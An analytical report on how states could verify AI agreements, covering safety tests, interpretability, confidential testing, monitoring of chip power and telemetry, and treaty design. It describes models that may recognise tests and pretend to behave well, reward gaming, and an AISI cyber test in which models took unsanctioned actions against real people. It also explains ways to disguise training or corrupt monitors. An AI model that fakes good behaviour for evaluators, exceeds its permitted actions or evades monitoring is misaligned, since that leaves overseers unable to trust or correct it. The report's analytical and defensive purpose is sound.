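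Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time, so he takes similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. The news publication Transformer had already raised the concern that GPT-6 Astra might be pretending to behave well to pass. Noticing a test doesn't prove that a model is pretending, because a well-behaved model may also notice and act as it would anyway. But an outsider who sees only the good results can't tell which kind of model produced them.

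A safety test can lose most of its value as evidence if unsafe models recognize it. Suppose a rival thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that a safe model passes the test 95 percent of the time. If an unsafe model passes 20 percent of the time, a pass raises the rival's confidence that the model is safe from 50 to 83 percent. If unsafe models usually recognize the test and pass 90 percent of the time, a pass raises that confidence only to 51 percent.

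An accident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, shows that a short test can miss dangerous behavior. In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. According to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. At the average rate, a tester who ran the challenge only 20 times would have had an 18 percent chance of seeing no unsanctioned action. iTnews's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI found no resulting harm and said the conditions did not reflect how customers use Mythos 5.

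AISI also searched about 40,000 transcripts of its earlier tests for similar behavior it might have missed, according to iTnews. A tester who records only whether a model solved the challenge can overlook what else the model did.

Models can also mistake reality for a test. In four other incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic then searched its old transcripts and found no other cases as severe. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts as part of that search. No human team could read so many, but to accept the result, a rival would have to trust one Claude model's judgment of another.

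### Looking inside the network

Interpretability could in principle avoid these problems, because researchers who could fully explain a network could look for a dangerous tendency directly, even if the model recognized that it was being tested. Nobody can yet explain a leading model that fully, and some researchers have turned to more modest aims.

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how the researcher Neel Nanda and his team moved to an approach built around testable tasks that bear on safety problems in today's models. One example that influenced him was Anthropic's research on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even partial interpretability tools can help here, because an evaluator who detects that a model has recognized a test knows to give its good behavior less weight.

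An imperfect tool can be useful to a developer, which can investigate each alarm it raises, but may still not persuade a rival. The rival would have to believe that the tool reads the network correctly and misses nothing important, and that the developer has not trained the model to produce misleading readings. Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods do not yet provide evidence that all AI experts would accept as conclusive, and hostile governments are likely to be harder to convince. The tools also need access to the network itself, which is among a developer's most valuable secrets.

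### What METR saw but could not publish

METR had seen far more evidence than most outsiders do when it estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz quotes METR's description of that evidence in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It included test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. In return for this access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material.

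In the public version of METR's roughly 100-page report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. But he said that publishing the details would risk giving others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also called the information commercially sensitive, so Anthropic had both safety and commercial reasons to keep it secret.

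Readers who doubt Anthropic must therefore trust METR instead. That is an improvement, because METR does not simply repeat the company's view. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reviewer can also judge whether the secrecy is reasonable. In March 2026, METR read the unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed the redactions against four criteria. METR had also seen unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

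A rival government would find this less reassuring. METR depended on Anthropic's cooperation, and in a few cases the company withheld relevant information it considered too sensitive. METR's understanding of what might slow progress changed several times as it received more detail, so the missing information could have changed it again. The main estimate is also imprecise. METR would not have been surprised by a true speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. If a treaty had set a limit of 1.5 times, METR could not have been confident that Anthropic had broken it, even with more access than a rival is likely to get.

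How much a developer needs to hide depends on what it is trying to prove. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the danger that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape their developers' control. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. Evidence about whether a developer can control its agents seems less useful to competitors than evidence about why its research is accelerating. A limit on the speed of progress may therefore be harder to verify, because checking it may require the evidence that developers most want to hide. Embedded evaluators would see such evidence for longer, but they would face the same restrictions on sharing it with a rival.

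Mowshowitz suggests that Congress could subpoena METR's full report. That would inform the US government, but the US and China have no such power over each other's companies.

### Testing a model without revealing it

In a safety test, the developer wants to keep its model's weights (the numbers adjusted during training) secret. The tester may need to hide the questions, because a test of knowledge about biological weapons can itself contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a way to protect both the weights and the questions. The two sides inspect a testing program together, run it on their private data and see only the agreed result. They can check in advance that the program will not store or send anything else, whereas a human inspector may remember anything they see. OpenMined (a nonprofit),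 AISI and Anthropic have already demonstrated such an exchange.

That demonstration relied on confidential computing, in which a chip works in an encrypted environment and issues a signed statement of which program and model it has loaded. Some recent Nvidia chips have this feature. But the parties must trust the company that designed the chip and manages its keys, which would be hard for a Chinese government that depends on an American designer. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, adds that current versions give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks and are generally impractical for the largest models. Harack considers confidential computing good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it if the US or China tried hard to break it.

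Zero-knowledge proofs depend on mathematics instead of a trusted chip. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. It can then prove that this model produced a given answer to a given question, and anyone can check the proof without learning the weights. However, proofs require so much computation that producing one has historically been many orders of magnitude slower than producing the answer. If a proof takes 10,000 times as long, proving a one-second answer takes almost three hours. Researchers have narrowed the gap in the past two years, and proofs fast enough for leading models may become feasible in the coming years.

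The parties can also record a model's questions and answers, rerun a random sample on a trusted computer and compare the results. If they rerun one answer in 100, a developer that secretly used a different model for 500 answers has less than a 1 percent chance of escaping detection, provided that the two models' answers differ. However, the same model can give different answers to the same question, because even the order in which chips add numbers can change the result. At the workshop, Roy Rinberg of Harvard University presented a prototype that overcomes this problem. The method also fails if the developer can leave answers out of the record.

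For the most sensitive secrets, Harack proposes a very secure data center that both sides oversee. The developer's own hardware would create commitments to its data during the original work. The developer would later bring the data to the center, where the commitments would expose any substitution. The testing program would run there, and only its result would leave the center. Each side would still have to confirm that the other had not tampered with the center's equipment and that the developer's hardware had made the original commitments correctly.

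One of the most practical early uses of these methods is to prove which version of a model is running. Without that proof, a developer could pass a test with one model and then serve customers another. Anthropic has promised to develop a prototype that ties a model's answers to a specific set of weights. This would also help developers themselves, because it can reveal whether an insider has tampered with a model.

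These methods can prove that a developer ran a test honestly, but they can't make the test better at detecting unsafe models. Developers could demonstrate only that a model did not lie when they tested it. Harack's suggestion that they could credibly demonstrate that their models will not lie to customers and regulators is therefore too strong. If unsafe models pass a test 90 percent of the time, as in the earlier example, the rival can be only 51 percent confident that the model is safe, even with flawless proof that the developer ran the test honestly.

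### How much evidence an agreement needs

Two countries can benefit from an agreement without proof that their models are safe. In the assurance game from the opening section, where c was 5 and x was 0.2, each country would choose care only if it was more than 60 percent confident that the other would too. Suppose a country starts at 40 percent, and an inspection clears a careful rival 95 percent of the time and a reckless one 30 percent of the time. If the rival passes, the country's confidence rises to 68 percent, which is enough for it to choose care.

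Several weak checks can also combine into a strong one. Baker and colleagues recommend combining largely independent sources of evidence, including security features in chips, external monitoring devices, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence. If three checks each catch 35 percent of violations and fail independently, together they catch 73 percent, which is more than the two thirds needed for the conditional commitment to work in the earlier example of two states with obedient AI. They would catch fewer if the same small group of loyal employees could defeat all three. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programs and interviews could be ready soonest, and that cheats can probably get around the technical methods until research on them advances.

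The quality of the agreed tests matters as well. Suppose both countries comply, but the tests miss a share m of the danger, so that each still loses m × c. With x at 0.2, care then pays when

p × (1 − m) × c > 3,

where p is again the probability that the rival is careful. The table shows how confident each country must be.

| Share of the danger that the tests miss | c = 5 | c = 10 | c = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
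| 0% | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 20% | 75% | 38% | 13% |
| 40% | No confidence is enough | 50% | 17% |
| 80% | No confidence is enough | No confidence is enough | 50% |

Poor tests can make an agreement impossible when the danger is moderate, because both countries give up speed and gain little safety. When the danger is very large, even tests that miss most of it can support an agreement, but the countries may still be in great danger even if both comply. In the bottom right cell, two countries that comply fully each still lose 24 of the original 30 points.

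Governments also won't know how much the tests miss, and they can easily underestimate it when models recognize that they are being tested. A government that trusts a good score too much may let its developers release a model that the government would otherwise have blocked. Verifying a limit on the computing power used for training would not depend on how a model behaves in a test, but inspectors would have to know what a rival's chips are doing, including any chips the rival has not declared.

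## Can states check how others use their AI chips?

Most proposals for verifying an AI agreement focus on compute, because chips are easier to track than the other inputs to AI development. Anyone with access can secretly copy data or an algorithm, but somebody has to manufacture, ship, house and power every chip. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) lists three advantages of focusing on compute. Large training runs use enough electricity to be detectable. Governments can deny rivals advanced chips through export controls. The number of operations that chips perform is a measurable, though rough, indication of a model's capability. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues expect compute to stay central however AI methods change, because specialized chips far outperform other hardware.

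The European Union's AI Act already places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. At the top speed Nvidia publishes for its A100, a chip from 2020, 10,000 chips would need about 37 days to reach that number. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. But developers calculate their own operation counts, and Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK all lack an independent technical way to check them.

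### Four claims to establish

Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four claims that an inspecting state must confirm:

- The operator has truthfully described its declared work, which is what it says its chips are doing.
- The declared work obeys the rules.
- The operator has accounted for all use of its known data centers.
- Nobody has a hidden data center, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could break the rules.

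If all four are true, nobody can have broken the rules using a large amount of compute, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of advanced chips running for several months.

A state that wants to cheat will violate whichever claim is hardest to check. Suppose inspectors would catch 90 percent of violations of each of the first three claims, but only 20 percent of hidden data centers. The state would then build a hidden data center and escape detection 80 percent of the time, even if checks on the other three claims improved. It might also combine several violations that are each too small to notice.

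The third claim depends on compute accounting. The operator logs what its chips did, and inspectors confirm as much of the log as they can, for example by rerunning a sample of the work in a data center that both sides trust. They then assess whether the unexplained chip time could be enough for a violation.

A power meter could help, since every operation uses energy, but it is only a rough check because a chip can use very different amounts of energy for the same number of operations. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates that, in the worst case, a perfect meter on an A100 chip would fail to rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the chip's capacity for the declared kind of work. In a trial on a real chip, the researchers hid work equal to 41 percent of capacity without using more energy than an honest operator might have used.

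If inspectors can also rerun the declared work, the worst case falls to about 34 percent, and further assumptions about the hidden work lower it to 5.9 percent. Both figures require inspectors to know how fast the chip was running, and nobody has a method ready to determine that.

In a data center with 100,000 A100s, hiding 5.9 percent of the computation for 90 days would conceal about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations. If the operator could combine that work into a single training run, the run would exceed the EU's threshold but reach only a seventh of the 10²⁶ in the American order. A lower limit therefore requires more accurate accounting.

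### Six ways to check

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification. Each could in principle confirm all four claims by itself, so a state that used several would have some protection if one failed.

| Layer | How it would work | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of their activity for confidential analysis | Most detailed view of what chips do | States may not trust the chip's suppliers, and may have to replace insecure chips |
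| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Operators could add them to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Analog sensors | Meters measure power use or other physical signals, and trusted computers rerun some of the work | Operators could add them to existing chips | Several technical problems remain unsolved |
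| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations privately | Simple, with precedents, and ready to set up | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted signals | A state may not need its rival's cooperation | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

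The last three methods, which depend on people, could be ready soonest. Whistleblower programs are also among the few that could reveal an undeclared data center, much as a defector revealed the size of the Soviet biological weapons program.

These methods work best when a project employs many people, but AI is taking over more of the research. The think tank IFP cites a simple forecast by METR that AI will do more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. A secret project might then need only a handful of loyal employees, so the methods that are most ready today could become less reliable.

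The technical layers take longer, partly because rivals may distrust each other's chips, as they would with confidential computing. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a network tap that needs no chip trusted by both sides. The tap sits on every cable between a data center and the outside world and sends inspectors only hashes of the traffic, short codes that work like the commitments in the previous section. Glass splitters in the cable let the operator see exactly what the inspectors receive, but not interfere with it.

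Inspectors could later pick hashes at random and require the operator to produce the matching data in a secure facility. With 3,200 checks, they would have a 96 percent chance of catching an operator that had misreported one record in a thousand, however much traffic there was. The tap would make it hard to get the results of secret work out of the data center, but it would not stop the work itself. The site would also need physical monitoring to ensure that no other cable or transmitter bypassed the tap.

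### Recognizing hidden training

When a model answers questions, the chip only has to calculate the model's output. During training, the chip must also work out how to change the numbers in the network, so processing the same text takes about three times as much computation. Several experiments in 2026 tested whether a monitor could recognize this difference without access to the model or its data.

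For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a graphics processor (GPU) used for AI. They made 930 five-second recordings while the GPU trained one of 17 language models, used one to answer prompts, or did one of 25 other things, such as sitting idle. A classifier (a program that sorts recordings into types) distinguished training, answering prompts and other activity with 97 percent accuracy, even for language models it had not been trained on.

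They then made 680 more recordings of training disguised in four ways. For each disguise, they trained the classifier on the other three and tested it on the one left out. It caught three of the disguises at least 99 percent of the time. It caught the hardest only 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model, until they added a rule that raised this to at least 98 percent. All the disguises slowed training, by 28 to 69 percent. A cheat would therefore need 1.4 to 3.3 times as much chip time, which would be harder to hide from compute accounting.

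*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses readings that Nvidia's chips already produce, such as temperature, power and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine of these readings at one-second intervals on nine types of GPU, during 1,404 runs of training and other work. Their classifier for detecting training was right 98.2 percent of the time. It was also at least 99 percent accurate on a type of GPU left out of the data it learned from, so inspectors might not need a new classifier for every new chip.

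Rahman and Tajdari also tested the classifier against people trying to evade it. Over five rounds, they invented 20 families of disguise and retrained the classifier after each round. It learned to recognize every disguise it had seen. In the last round, the evaders could study the previous version of the classifier, and the retrained one caught 43 to 87 percent of the disguises it had not yet seen. Training spread over several GPUs was easier to catch, with a detection rate of at least 99.6 percent. This is encouraging because the most capable models need many GPUs.

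A serious weakness of the built-in readings is that the operator controls the software that reports them. Rahman and Tajdari's results therefore apply to a hostile state only if the chips can stop it from falsifying the readings. An outside probe avoids this problem, but inspectors would have to install it and guard it against tampering.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 GPU and fitted a monitor only to the current drawn during permitted work. The monitor raised an alarm whenever the current looked different, so unlike the usual approach, it needed no examples of forbidden work. On the test day, it detected all 188 complete episodes of training that he had hidden among permitted work. The episodes lasted between 5 seconds and 4 minutes, and the median delay before an alarm was 3.0 seconds.

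An alarm from this monitor means only that the GPU is doing something undeclared. The monitor was also in alarm 99.8 percent of the time during undeclared work unrelated to AI. When Kimpson left one kind of permitted work out of the monitor's training recordings, it flagged all such work. A large data center does many kinds of work, and the inspectors would need recordings of each.

An operator who wants to cheat could also corrupt these reference recordings. The monitor can then miss hidden training while still raising no alarm on permitted work, so nobody notices that it has failed. The absence of alarms is therefore poor evidence of compliance by itself. Inspectors would have to supervise the recordings and regularly test the monitor with work it should flag, though even these tests can miss some kinds of corruption.

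Kimpson used one GPU and a model with 168 million weights, which is tiny by 2026 standards. He also didn't test his monitor against cheaters who adapted their disguises to it. The three experiments show that a monitor can learn a good deal about what chips are doing, but not how well monitoring would work in a data center with 100,000 GPUs, against a government that had years to prepare.

### Eleven thousand alarms an hour

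Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate per GPU, inspectors monitoring 100,000 GPUs separately would receive about 11,400 false alarms an hour, or 273,000 a day.

The real number could be much lower or higher, because one alarm is too few to estimate the long-run rate reliably. The GPU was also idle for all but half an hour of the 8.8 hours. The monitor raised no alarms during the half hour when the GPU was serving a model, but that is too short a test to rule out a rate as high as 6.3 false alarms an hour. At that rate, 100,000 busy GPUs would produce 630,000 false alarms an hour.

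Inspectors could reduce the problem by acting only when many GPUs raise alarms at once. Suppose each false alarm lasts ten seconds and the alarms are independent. About 32 of the 100,000 GPUs would be giving false alarms at any moment. If the operator used 1,000 GPUs for hidden training and the monitors worked, more than 1,000 GPUs would be giving alarms at the same time. Inspectors could ignore fewer than 200 simultaneous alarms and still catch the hidden training, with almost no risk of a false accusation.

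However, false alarms on different GPUs may well share a cause. For example, a software update could change how every GPU in a building behaves. In a small side test, Kimpson found that a reference made from a few minutes of one day's work wrongly flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days. With that reference, thousands of GPUs could raise false alarms at once, which is also what a real violation could look like. Making the reference from recordings over several days reduced the problem.

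Another approach is to put one meter on the whole building. During a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a program that finds this rhythm in a data center's power use and follows it as it speeds up and slows down. The program needs an ordinary meter that takes at least two readings a second.

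In simulations, the program detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs within five minutes. The best disguise found hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods. Because evidence builds up over time, the program still caught 87 percent of the disguised runs within a day. It would not have caught most of the rest even with more time. In tests with a small model, the disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same training result by 93 percent.

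The table compares the false alarms that each method would produce at a site with 100,000 chips.

| Method | Rate in the tests | At 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in readings (Rahman and Tajdari) | 3.06% of recordings without training | About 3,100 chips under suspicion at any time |
| A probe on each chip (Kimpson) | 1 in 8.8 hours per chip | About 11,400 alarms an hour |
| One meter for the site (Kimpson and colleagues) | About 0.1% per day of observation | One alarm in about three years |

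The single meter looks far better, but its results come from simulated power data, and the team had no measurements from a real data center to check their model of ordinary AI use. Some innocent work, such as processing a large batch of documents, may produce a power pattern similar to that of training. Inspectors also couldn't use the meter to tell permitted training from forbidden training. It would suit an agreement that banned all training at a site, but an agreement to slow development would allow some training at most sites. Inspectors would then need to know how large each run was, which a power meter measures poorly.

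Inspections can make up for some of these weaknesses, even if inspectors don't follow up every alarm. Suppose again that 1,000 of the 100,000 GPUs are secretly training, and that each raises one alarm in an hour. With the false alarms from the other GPUs, there would be about 12,250 alarms, of which 8 percent are real. If inspectors investigate 50 alarms at random, they have a 99 percent chance of picking at least one that is real. If only 10 GPUs are cheating, the chance is 4 percent. Random investigation therefore works well against large violations, provided that inspectors can find out afterwards what a GPU was doing.

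Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an investigation but does not by itself prove a violation. The operator might first use its logs to explain the alarm, then rerun the work in a secure facility, and admit inspectors only if doubts remained. A state would reveal its secrets only in the few cases that reached the later steps. This procedure also makes an agreement less likely to collapse over a harmless fault.

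### How soon could this work?

Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules about data centers in 2025 but could probably do so after a few years of serious effort. Their plan requires special monitoring hardware in data centers and a jointly overseen facility like the one described in the previous section. They reached this conclusion using deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as that algorithms would improve quickly and that governments would use AI for secret work that an agreement also had to cover.

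Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think some checks could begin even sooner, because physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure no one removes any. They could also limit the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, might have fast connections inside the group and slow ones to everything else. The chips could still send text to customers, but they could not efficiently join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code.

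Limits on the connections between chips would also avoid much of the false-alarm problem, because they make large training runs impractical and leave less for inspectors to detect. But they would prevent permitted training on those chips too. States would have to divide their chips between training and other uses, and inspectors would have to make sure that nobody rewired the restricted ones.

The engineering is much less advanced than the plans. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most were the least developed. These include meters built into chips and mathematical proofs of how a developer trained a model. He cites an estimate that built-in controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work had begun in April 2026, when he was writing, they would be in wide use between late 2031 and 2034.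 According to IFP, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI to fully automate AI research by 2028.

Equipment that operators can add to existing chips would be ready sooner. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one type, a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and monitors it, in under two years. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration version of their network tap in a few months. A demonstration would still fall far short of equipment that can withstand a hostile state. Baker and colleagues suggest a plausible solution to every problem they identify, but warn that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies.

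Ansari proposes a standard that is somewhat easier to meet. It may be impossible to build equipment that nobody can tamper with, but AI monitors could show when somebody has tampered with them, like the seals nuclear inspectors rely on. A state that interfered with a monitor would then at least reveal that it had something to hide.

These views are closer than they seem, because the optimists assume serious effort and political will, while Ansari describes what exists without them. If an agreement became urgent in 2027, states could begin with inspectors, cameras, whistleblowers and limits on connections. They would have to give inspectors much more access than many governments have accepted in the past. Better technology would make verification less intrusive.

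So far, the effort has been small. The two experiments with current probes relied on one company, Amodo Design, which hosts an H200 fitted with measuring equipment. Fellowship programs supported several of the researchers. Kimpson and colleagues plan to test their method on real training across many GPUs but do not yet have the hardware.

Calls for a larger effort are growing. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. The next month, IFP proposed a consortium of government and industry to build verification technology, with shared equipment for testing it, prizes, and eventually a fully verifiable data center. It also called for research programs at the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the US military's research agency. Neither the consortium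 nor the research programs had been funded.

### Hidden chips

Monitoring a data center does not help if the forbidden work happens somewhere else. Satellites can find the largest sites, but smaller ones are harder to recognize. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, estimates that a site with the equivalent of 10,000 Nvidia H100s uses about 10 megawatts. An electricity company would notice a customer that large but could not tell from its power use alone that it was running AI.

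Scher and Thiergart therefore want inspectors to track AI chips from the factory onward, as well as look for secret buildings. This works only if the records are very accurate. Suppose a country owns two million AI chips and inspectors can locate 99 percent of them. The missing 20,000 would be enough for two secret sites of 10,000 chips each. The missing chips might be broken or recorded incorrectly, but inspectors would have no way to be sure.

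New chips could report their location, for example by measuring how long messages take to reach servers around the world. This is reliable only if each chip protects a secret digital key that proves its identity. If a state extracted the key, it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

### What chip monitoring cannot show

Even perfect monitoring would not show that a permitted model is safe, because a model trained within a compute limit may still be dangerous. Kimpson's monitor responded the same way when the GPU discarded every change to the model, so it could not detect whether training had any effect. To learn what a model can do, inspectors would still need the imperfect tests described in the previous section.

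Better algorithms make a fixed limit weaker over time. Suppose developers need half as much compute each year to reach a given level of capability. States would have to lower a limit of 10²⁶ operations to 1.25 × 10²⁵ within three years to hold models to the same capability. In the earlier example, 100,000 A100s could hide 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, even under the best conditions for inspectors. The margin of error would then be larger than the limit. Verification would have to become more accurate as fast as algorithms improved, and faster if chips improved too.

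Research on better algorithms can also use much less compute than training a leading model, and AI agents increasingly do this research. An agent designing an experiment runs an existing model, as does a customer's agent writing software for a shop, so a monitor that looks for training would not distinguish between them. This matters for pacing because IFP wants to slow only the riskiest automated research and move the compute to customers and safety work. To check that, inspectors would need confidential analysis of what the agents were doing as well as power measurements.

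The remaining gap in verification is hardware spread across small sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that one large training run could be split across sites with about 5,000 chips each. Twenty such sites would have as many chips as the giant data center in the examples above, and none would stand out. Inspectors could monitor smaller sites too, but they would then have to enter many more buildings, most of them owned by businesses with no interest in building advanced AI.

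Once a dangerous model exists, someone may be able to misuse it with far fewer chips than it took to train. Baker and colleagues think only chip security features and network taps might detect this misuse. Power sensors would probably miss it among ordinary errors, and the few people involved could more easily keep it secret.

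## What would an agreement among developers and states need?

Inspectors can only check compliance with a rule that exists, and no rule yet limits AI development in both the US and China. An agreement has to limit something that outsiders can measure, and it has to bind enough developers to reduce the danger. The side that is behind needs a reason to join, and both sides must expect a response if they cheat.

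### What to limit

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), by Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman, proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before exceeding each limit. Altman and Brockman want limits even if alignment succeeds, because people might still be unable to control a perfectly aligned system that they could not begin to understand.

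They consider perplexity, used alongside other tests, the most promising yardstick. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested it earlier that month. It measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, before developers refine the model with reinforcement learning. The model reads one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

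log-perplexity = the average of −ln p.

A lower score means better predictions. OpenAI tests its models on a fixed sample of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The scores and abilities in the table come from The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The middle column shows each score as the typical probability a model gives the correct token.

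| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI's models could do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | Hold a fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| 0.91 | 40% | Reason usefully step by step (GPT-4) |
| 0.76 | 47% | Answer long-standing questions in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown, though Pachocki expects new abilities |

Pachocki wants developers to stop at a first limit until they can monitor AI much better, for example with a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. A fixed compute limit doesn't account for better algorithms, whereas perplexity reflects at least part of the improvement they bring.

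Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 with figures that support this criticism of compute limits but also weaken the case for perplexity. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, he disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. They would have fallen below the reporting threshold in President Biden's order. The evidence against perplexity comes from his comparison of the perplexity of OpenAI's older models with their scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests.

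| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without changing its perplexity, so limiting perplexity alone would push developers to use more reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that badly designed rewards can teach AI agents to chase scores or develop other unwanted aims.

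He also thinks developers could easily game the measure, because a developer facing this limit wants a bad score, which is much easier to produce than a good one. For instance, a developer could leave code like OpenAI's out of the training data, and the model would do worse on the test while remaining dangerous in other ways.

Technical work could fix some of these problems. Developers split text into tokens differently, which makes their models' scores hard to compare, but researchers can measure prediction per character instead. A neutral body could keep the test text secret and run the test with the confidential methods described earlier. Kaplan would add tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and measurements of how much AI speeds up research. He also suggests embedded auditors and a delay before developers use a new model to build its successor.

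Altman and Brockman also want other tests, so they disagree with Kaplan mainly about how much weight to give perplexity. They leave harder questions open. Pachocki's plan does not specify the monitoring milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to Reuters, as cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Researchers can estimate the risk at each level of capability, but governments or the public would have to decide how much risk to accept.

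An agreement could also set conditions for slowing down instead of permanently limiting the speed of development. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) suggests agreeing in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, or more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests. If the signs appeared faster than safeguards improved, developers would slow or pause specified work. Rivals might find this easier to accept because it would require little of them until the danger was visible. But they would still have to agree that a warning sign had appeared, at a time when stopping would mean giving up a lot.

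The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about human extinction from AI, would restrict AI training without waiting for warning signs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by the team's Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The ban would cover even a training run like that of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

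Such a low limit would require very accurate checks. In the previous section's example, a data center with 100,000 chips could hide computation equal to 14 times the treaty's limit in 90 days. Scher and colleagues would therefore begin by giving inspectors ongoing physical access to chips. They would also ban groups of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

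The treaty also restricts research on better algorithms, though inspectors would find that harder to check than large training runs.

### Which parties must join

In The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable*, Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, describes two linked races, one between companies and one between countries. A company that holds back may lose users and investors to other companies. A government could solve this by restricting all its companies at once, but it hesitates because companies abroad would remain unrestricted. An agreement between governments would address the race between countries, but each government would still need domestic law to make its companies comply.

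American companies also risk breaking antitrust law if they agree on limits privately. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and a pact to hold back better models could look like such an agreement. A safety motive might not protect the companies, since the Supreme Court rejected that defense in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), where engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding kept the public safe.

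Under antitrust law, sharing test methods is less risky for companies than agreeing on capability limits, and companies can lobby together for a law that binds them all. The Defense Production Act also gives them a defense against antitrust suits for some government-sponsored voluntary agreements. Whether to use that act or pass a new one is a political choice.

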